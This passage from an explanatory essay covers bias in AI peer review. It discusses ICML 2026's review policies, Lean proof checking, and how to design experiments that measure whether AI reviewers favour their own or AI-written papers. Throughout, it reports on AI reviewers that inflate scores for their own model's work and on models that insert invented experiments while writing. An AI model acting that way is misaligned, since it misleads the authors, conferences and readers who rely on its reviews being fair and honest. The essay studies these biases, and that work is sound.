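We can still calculate a worst case, in which every AI-written paper was reviewed under the looser rule. According to Dudík, Pangram's detector found signs of AI in 63% of the reviews of papers under the looser rule and 48% of the reviews of papers under the ban. Authors required the ban for 29.4% of the papers, and ICML randomly moved a tenth of the others under it for its experiment, so the average for the whole conference is about 57%. In the worst case, then, 63% of the reviews of AI-written papers would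 have been AI-assisted instead of 57%. With an interaction effect of 0.376 points, that adds only 0.02 points to these papers' average rating.

The sorting had little effect partly because so many reviewers ignored the ban. About 34,000 of 87,000 reviews came from reviewers under the looser rule. If all of them had used AI and nobody under the ban had, then in the worst case 61% of the reviews of AI-written papers would have been AI-assisted, compared with 39% for the whole conference, and the extra bonus would have been 0.08 points. Stricter enforcement could concentrate the bias more, although the limited AI help that the looser rule allows may have little effect on ratings.

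The split between authors matters too. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a survey of 74 past reviewers before the conference, about half said they would require the ban as authors. If half of all authors had done so, the second group would have been smaller and the AI-assisted reviews more concentrated in it.

ICML's randomized experiment provides some direct evidence. For 940 papers with reviewers randomly assigned to each rule, ratings under the looser rule were 0.002 points higher on a six-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.067 to +0.071). Reviewers are therefore unlikely to have been much more lenient overall under one rule than the other, but an interaction effect might not be visible in an average across all papers. The looser rule increased the share of reviews with signs of AI by about 13 percentage points,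 so an interaction effect of 0.376 points would raise ratings of AI-written papers by about 0.05 points. If a tenth of the papers were AI-written, the overall average would rise by only 0.005 points.

ICML's policy said that the program chairs would compensate for any systematic score differences between the two groups of reviewers. That could correct for general leniency but not for an interaction effect, because lowering every rating by the same amount leaves the advantage of AI-written papers in place. The policy did keep reviewers from seeing which rule the authors had chosen, so they couldn't treat it as a clue about who wrote the paper.

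### Results that a machine can check

A reviewer's preferences matter less when there is an outside test of whether a result is correct. Mathematicians can use Lean, a program that checks proofs written as code. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how Lean reduces the need for mathematicians to check one another's work by hand. Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic and established results, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a model wrote it.

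AI companies now use the proof checker Lean on a large scale. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that the withdrawn preprints contained a sign error, the kind of mistake that a proof checker catches. *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, 2026) reports that about 45% of the manuscripts, or roughly 325, came with proof code that a computer can check. Readers can confirm those proofs without trusting OpenAI or an AI reviewer, but someone still has to judge the arguments in the other 400 or so.

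Checked proofs can also be cheap to produce. The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* reports that an earlier set of ten results, each with a Lean certificate, cost about $2,000 in computing.

A person still has to confirm that the code proves the paper's claim. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes AxiomProver, a system that translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and then develops a proof. A separate checker verifies every step, and mathematicians write the accompanying explanation. If the translation changed the problem, the proof could be correct but answer a different question.

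Most other fields have no equivalent of Lean, but reviewers can check a paper's code and records. Wang and colleagues describe a study in which access to code, logs and execution traces raised audit accuracy from 55% to 82%. Without such material, a reviewer may be unable to tell a sound paper from a flawed one. Bichler and Gopal describe a journal founded by AI agents, where referees who saw only the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts but also 10 of 16 corrected versions.

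AI can't yet do all of this checking reliably on its own. In a randomized study of 103 teams that assessed whether social science results could be reproduced, Wang and colleagues report success rates of 94% for human teams, 91% for teams with AI assistance and about 37% for teams led by AI.

Proof checking also can't show whether a theorem is worth publishing, since Lean accepts any correct proof, however trivial the result. Reviewers at ICLR 2026 scored papers on soundness, presentation and contribution. Kitch and Shah found that the contribution score provided 47% of the information these three scores gave about a paper's overall rating, more than either of the others. If a machine settled correctness, acceptance would depend even more on judgments of importance, which AI reviewers seem to make less reliably.

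AI-written research may also be weakest on importance. Bichler and Gopal describe an experiment in which AI agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies over twelve weeks. In blind comparisons with recent preprints by people, these studies did better on experimental rigor but worse on novelty and significance. A bias toward AI-written papers could therefore do the most harm when the choice is among papers that are all correct.

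## How to design a study that measures the bias in scientific review

The estimates of how many ICLR decisions a bias would change ranged from 25 to 100 because they relied on two measurements that differed by a factor of four, neither of which came from an experiment. Researchers could run an experiment with current models at modest cost. Most of the work would be ruling out other reasons for a high score.

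### Crossing authors with reviewers

The study needs papers by humans, by model A and by model B. Human experts, model A and model B each score all of them without being told who wrote what. Each score is then

score = paper quality + reviewer leniency + own-model term + chance

The own-model term applies only when a model scores its own paper. Suppose the average scores are as follows.

| Papers by | Score from A | Score from B | Score from experts |
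|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| Model A | 6.8 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Model B | 6.2 | 6.6 | 6.3 |

A scores its own papers 0.6 points above B's, but A's papers may be better. A also scores its own papers 0.3 points higher than B does, but A may be more lenient. Subtracting one model's gap from the other's removes both explanations:

(6.8 − 6.2) − (6.5 − 6.6) = 0.7

The quality of A's papers affects both the 6.8 and the 6.5, so it cancels. A's leniency also cancels, because it affects both the 6.8 and the 6.2. This leaves the sum of A's and B's own-model terms.

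Scores from only two models aren't enough to determine how much of the 0.7 points of bias comes from each. If A's papers are 0.6 points better than B's, A is unbiased and B overrates its own papers by 0.7. If B's papers are 0.1 points better, B is unbiased and A overrates its own by 0.7. Both cases produce the same four scores, so adding more papers doesn't help distinguish them.

The experts' scores make it possible to separate each model's self-preference from a real difference in quality. The experts rate A's papers 0.1 points above B's. A rates its own papers 0.6 points above B's, so its self-preference is 0.5 points. B rates its own papers 0.1 points above A's, though the experts rate them 0.1 points below, so its self-preference is 0.2 points.

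The study includes human-written papers to measure source bias, which would otherwise look like leniency. A scores human papers 0.4 points below the experts' scores but B's papers only 0.1 points below, so A gives another model's paper 0.3 points more than a human paper of equal quality. The same calculation gives 0.2 points for B.

A third model could replace the experts in dividing the 0.7, since none of the papers compared would be its own. But it might still be more similar to one of the two models than to the other. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, tested whether 18 models from six families made the same errors more often than the difficulty of the questions would predict. Models that shared more of these errors also tended to endorse each other's answers too readily, with correlations of about 0.5 on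 one set of questions and 0.45 on another.

### If the experts are biased

All of this assumes that the experts are unbiased, but the estimates of source bias depend on that more than the estimates of self-preference do. Suppose the experts dislike machine-written prose and take 0.3 points off every paper by A or B. The gap between A's and B's papers stays at 0.1, so the estimates of self-preference don't change. The estimates of source bias rise by 0.3 points, to 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B.

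If the experts disliked only A's style, the division would change too. They would rate A's papers 0.2 points below B's, and the self-preference estimates would become 0.8 for A and −0.1 for B. The sum would still be 0.7, because it doesn't use the experts' scores.

A judge's preferences about style can also distort the measurement. Spiliopoulou and colleagues point out that a judge could inflate its own scores and still appear neutral if it favors long answers but writes short ones. Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring length and other stylistic features and adding them to the regression, though they may miss some that matter.

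The formula also assumes that a reviewer's scores rise by one point for each one-point rise in quality. A reviewer whose scores rise by less would seem to favor whichever group has the weaker papers. The regression can estimate a separate slope for each reviewer, but it is safer to make the groups nearly equal in quality.

### Holding the science fixed

One way to do that is to have A and B write up the same research. The researchers give each model the method, code, results and figures from a finished human project, but not the text of the paper. They then have three papers on the same results: the original, A's version and B's version. A difference in scores can't come from a better idea or larger gains on a benchmark.

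While writing, a model may add scientific content that wasn't in the project, such as an invented experiment. Someone who doesn't know which model wrote a version should check each of its claims against the project's records. The researchers should decide in advance whether to correct or drop versions with additions, since dropping many would leave only each model's most careful work.

*Style over Substance?* (2026) used a related design on 504 anonymized papers from ICLR 2026. It changed features such as how confident the writing sounded, and used one model for all the rewriting so that differences between AI reviewers couldn't come from differences between rewriters. That works for studying style, but a study of self-preference has to vary the writer, and it should give every writer the same instructions and page limit.

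The three versions can still differ in clarity, so reviewers should score presentation separately from soundness and contribution, which should be the same in all three.

This design can't detect whether a model also favors its own ideas. Testing that requires papers that the models produced from start to finish. The quality of those papers is harder to equalize, and the expert scores matter more.

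The projects should also be new to the reviewers. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the titles of decided ICLR 2026 papers and asked for each paper's first author. It gave a name for 27 papers and was right every time. An older version, Opus 4.6, accepted all 11 decided papers that it said it recognized, when about five would have been expected. A model that remembers a paper's success could raise its score for all three versions, or only for the original, whose wording it may have seen. Using papers still under review avoids most of this problem, though authors often post them online early.

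### Planting known errors

Expert scores are opinions, so it helps to include some papers where the right verdict is known. A specialist puts the same error into all three versions of a paper, such as a method that uses test data during training or a proof that divides by a quantity that can be zero. The reviewers also get copies without the error, because a reviewer that complains about everything would find every error.

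Suppose model A finds 60% of the planted errors in model B's versions and 45% of the same errors in its own. A may be favoring its own writing, or errors may be harder to find in A's prose. If B finds 55% in both, the prose isn't the reason, and A is 15 percentage points more lenient on its own versions. This resembles the matched control that Roytburg and colleagues used for wrong answers, except that here both versions contain the same mistakes. A person planted all the errors, so neither model can miss one because it made that error itself.

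The errors need to be moderately hard to find, because no difference can appear if reviewers catch nearly all of them or nearly none. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* describes an experiment at a large machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw. The researchers should test the errors on models outside the study and keep those that the models catch in about half of their reviews.

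The test still works despite human reviewers' poor record, because the researchers already know where the errors are. But that record suggests that the experts may miss real flaws when they score the other papers. This would make the study less precise, but it would bias the result only if the experts missed more flaws in one author's papers than in another's.

### Separating stated from actual authorship

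Judges react to authorship labels even when the text stays the same, so researchers should vary a paper's stated author separately from its actual author. Each version could have no label, or a label saying that a human, A or B wrote it. Researchers can then measure the effect of the writing by comparing the unlabeled versions, and the effect of the label by comparing the same version under different labels.

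Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) carried out the label half of this design on real submissions in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*. In 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, they replaced only the required section on AI use, with statements ranging from "no AI" to an AI author. Six AI reviewers, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, rated the versions.

All six gave lower average ratings when the statement said AI had done all the work than when it said the authors had used no AI. Saying that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments significantly lowered the ratings from three of the six. Saying that AI had helped with writing, code or research made no significant difference for any of them.

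Such a penalty could hide a preference for machine writing. If a reviewer adds 0.3 points for A's prose and subtracts 0.3 for the statement that A wrote the paper, a study that leaves these statements in place will find no bias. In the crossed design, the main comparison should therefore use papers without these statements.

Leysen and colleagues used one wording for each level of AI use and note that a reviewer may react to the wording as much as to the level. Using several wordings per level would separate these effects. Three of their statements about AI use named ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as the research agent. A study of self-preference needs statements like these so that a reviewer can be told its own model did the work.

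### Hiding identities and order

To hide who wrote a paper, the researchers have to remove acknowledgments, links to code, file properties and any hidden instructions, as well as the authors' names. They also have to put every version into the same template, because a difference in formatting could reveal the author or affect the score directly.

Each AI review should take place in a new conversation, so that the reviewer doesn't judge one version by comparing it with an earlier one. If the study includes pairwise comparisons, the reviewer should see each pair in both orders.

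Each expert should read only one version of a paper, because someone who reads two will guess the purpose of the study. The researchers can split the experts into three groups and the papers into three sets. The first group reads the human version of the first set, A's version of the second and B's version of the third, and the other groups rotate the versions. Every version then gets expert scores, and a strict expert affects the scores of all three kinds of paper equally.

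### How often AI reviewers repeat their scores

A single AI score is partly chance, because a model can rate the same paper differently on another run. The largest test on recent models, *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss 2026, University of Auckland), collected nearly 14,000 AI reviews of 200 ICLR papers, with ten runs for each paper. GPT-6-Sol, the most consistent model, gave the same score in all ten runs for 56.5% of the papers. For GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna, the share was in the low thirties. The title calls the 56.5% "drift", but it is the share of papers whose score did not change. Depending on the model, scores stayed within one point for 91.5% to 100% of papers.

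Guo measured how often a model's verdict changes when it reviews the same paper again. Four Claude and Gemini models reviewed about 24 ICLR 2027 papers twice, and each model switched between accept and reject on one to five papers.

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, found much more noise in an older and smaller model. They had GPT-4o-mini rate 11,513 ICLR 2025 submissions three times from their titles and abstracts. The reliability of one rating, meaning the share of the variation that reflects lasting differences between papers, was 0.417. Averaging several runs raises it:

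reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of runs and r is the reliability of a single run. Averaging five runs gives a reliability of 2.085 / 2.668, or 0.78. In a smaller test on 232 papers, averaging five runs raised the correlation with human scores from 0.396 to 0.482.

Human reviewers often disagree with one another. Huang and Zhou put the reliability of a single human rating at 0.327. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) found that independent reviewers ranked two papers in the same order 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In NeurIPS's 2014 experiment, two committees reviewed the same 166 papers and disagreed on 43, according to *The Review Lottery* (2026). *APRES* (2026) ran a similar test with AI committees and found their decisions much more stable.

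These comparisons make the models look better than they should, because running a model twice is like asking one person twice, while the human figures compare different people, who may disagree for good reasons. A reviewer can also be perfectly consistent by giving every paper the same score. Guo found that GPT-6.1 Sol gave 23 of 24 papers a 2 on ICLR's four-point scale. Twenty models together gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, while human reviewers did so in 60 of 72.

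A preference of a quarter of a point might never show up on such a scale, so researchers should also ask for a finer judgment, such as each paper's percentile among all submissions. When Guo had the models estimate this percentile, GPT-6.1 Sol's estimates separated accepted from rejected papers with an AUC of 0.66. Its ratings had an AUC of 0.49, which is no better than guessing.

Repeating reviews also doesn't protect against a change of model. Opus 4.6 rated 82% of the 24-paper sample 3 or 4, while Opus 5.5, released seven months later, gave those ratings to 12%. If a company updated its model halfway through a study, the shift in ratings could be far larger than any self-preference. Researchers need to fix the exact version and run the reviews in random order over a short period, so that any unannounced update affects all the groups alike.

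### How many papers the study needs

The right unit for counting is the paper, because a hundred reviews of one paper still describe only that paper. The number needed is about

n = (2.8 × standard deviation ÷ effect)²

The standard deviation is of the score differences within each paper, such as A's score for its own version minus A's score for B's. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

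With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a study needs (4.2 ÷ 0.5)², or about 71, papers to detect an effect of 0.5 points. Detecting an effect one-fifth that size, 0.1 points, takes 25 times as many papers, or 1,764. The two estimates from ICLR's records were 0.376 and 0.096 points, and detecting effects of those sizes would take about 125 and 1,914 papers.

The standard deviation is a guess until someone runs a pilot, but ICML's randomized comparison offers a rough check. It had 940 papers and a 95% margin of error of 0.069 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.08 on its six-point scale. With that standard deviation, a study would need about 914 papers to detect a difference of 0.1 points.

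Repeating reviews reduces the number of papers needed, but only up to a point. Suppose the standard deviation of 1.5 (a variance of 2.25) combines a variance of 1.25 from chance differences between runs and 1.0 from lasting differences in how the reviewer responds to particular papers. Averaging five runs cuts the chance part to 0.25, which lowers the number of papers needed for an effect of 0.1 from 1,764 to 980. Even with unlimited runs, the study would need 784.

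AI reviews are cheap enough to collect in the tens of thousands. Leysen and colleagues paid about 5.8 cents each for 23,652 of them. A study in which two models each review three versions of 1,764 papers twice needs 21,168 reviews, which would cost about $1,200 at that price.

Expert scores limit how precisely a study can measure each model's self-preference. First-round ratings of the same ICLR 2025 paper had a variance of about 2.05, so the difference between two experts' scores has a standard deviation of about 2 points. If A's and B's versions of 200 papers each get one expert score, the average gap between the versions has a margin of error of about 0.28 points. A study could then measure the sum of the two self-preferences precisely but be unable to tell 0.5 and 0.2 from 0.35 each. With a limited budget for experts, it makes sense to report the sum as the main result.

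### Randomized trials at real conferences

The crossed experiment measures scores, but not how reading an AI review affects people's decisions. To measure that, a conference has to assign AI reviews at random.

The closest precedent is an experiment ICLR ran in 2025. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul et al., 2025) describes a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 that read human reviews and suggested improvements, such as making a vague complaint more specific. The organizers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups. They selected none of the reviews in the first group for feedback, half in the second and all in the third. In total they selected 22,467 reviews and left 22,364 as controls.

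Thakkar and colleagues used an intent-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone selected for feedback with everyone not selected, whether or not they received or used it. About 8% of the selected reviews never received feedback, mostly because the system found nothing to improve, and only 26.6% of the reviewers who received it made changes. Including the rest dilutes the measured effect but keeps the groups comparable. Reviewers who revise their reviews are probably more diligent to begin with, so comparing only them with the unselected group would mix the effect of the feedback with that of diligence.

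Selecting reviews for feedback made them slightly longer but didn't significantly affect how scores changed. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for the roughly 7,700 papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% for the roughly 3,850 others. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly −0.3 to +3.3 percentage points, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate effect. The result is also weak evidence about AI reviewers that rate papers, because the trial tested feedback on human reviews, and the system had no access to the reviewers' scores and didn't add criticisms of its own.

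A trial could give every paper one extra AI review, assigned at random to model A or model B. The conference would use disclosures and a detector to record which model the authors had used. Random assignment gives both reviewers a similar mix of papers, even if authors who use A write better ones than authors who use B. The difference of differences again gives the sum of the two self-preferences, and nobody has to commission papers. Rating compression could still distort the result if one model uses a narrower range of scores than the other.

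To measure source bias, the conference would subtract the average of two human ratings of each paper from its one AI rating, then compare the average difference for AI-written papers with that for human-written papers. The gap between these averages is the interaction effect. Suppose the conference receives 19,500 papers, about 1,750 of them mostly AI text, as ICLR 2026 did. If the differences for individual papers have a standard deviation of 1.75 points, the trial could reliably detect an interaction effect of about 0.12 points or more. The lower of the two estimates from ICLR's records is slightly smaller than that, so even a trial of this size could not reliably detect it.

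Measuring the effect of AI reviews on decisions requires one more random choice. The conference collects an AI review for every paper but shows it to the committee for only a random half of them. The hidden reviews can't influence anyone, so the difference in acceptance rates between the halves is the effect of showing the reviews. The conference should randomize whole papers rather than individual reviewers, because reviewers of the same paper read one another's comments.

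Assigning the review itself also avoids a weakness of ICML's 2026 trial, which assigned rules that many reviewers broke. That trial could randomize only the 1,920 reviewers who had accepted either rule and whose papers all allowed the looser one, and these reviewers may differ from the rest.

### What to preregister

A study with three kinds of author, several reviewers and many types of score offers dozens of comparisons, and a few will look significant by chance. Researchers can guard against this by preregistering the study, which means publishing the analysis plan before seeing the results. Guo preregistered four tests of whether AI reviews agree with ICLR's 2027 decisions. Those decisions didn't exist yet, so nobody could have fitted the analysis to them. The plans cover up to 1,000 papers, and the results are due on December 16, 2026.

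For a study of bias, the plan should fix at least these points:

- **The main result.** This could be the sum of the two self-preferences on the overall rating, with a two-sided test. Switching to a one-sided test afterward could halve the p-value.
- **The other tests and how to correct for their number.** Leysen and colleagues used Holm's method. With ten tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on until one fails.
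- **The models, prompts and number of runs.** Otherwise researchers could try several prompts and report the one with the largest bias.
- **Which papers and reviews to leave out.** The plan should cover papers that a model recognizes, versions with invented results, and refusals. Google's safety filter blocked all of Gemini 4 Argon's reviews of three papers in Leysen and colleagues' study because of an image.
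- **The smallest bias that matters.** A non-significant result from 70 papers is not evidence of fairness. If the researchers decide beforehand that less than 0.1 points is negligible, they can claim to have found no meaningful bias only when the whole confidence interval lies between −0.1 and +0.1. With 1,764 papers and a standard deviation of 1.5, the margin of error is 0.07, so an estimate of 0.02 would pass and an estimate of 0.05 would not.
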